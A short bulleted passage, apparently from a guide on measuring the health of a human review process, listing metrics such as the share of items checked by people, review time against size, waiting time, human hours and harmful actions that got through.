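- **Share of items reviewed** by a person other than the author, and the share that only software checked.
- **Review time against size.** Mitchell and colleagues treat it as a warning sign if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if complicated items take no longer than simple ones.
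- **Requests for more information**, which should become more common as the stakes rise.
- **Waiting time**, including the age of the oldest items that nobody has opened.
- **Hours of human work**, counting repairs and, where possible, the time of people outside the organisation.
- **Harmful actions that got through**, as a total as well as a rate, with a record of which checks each one had passed.
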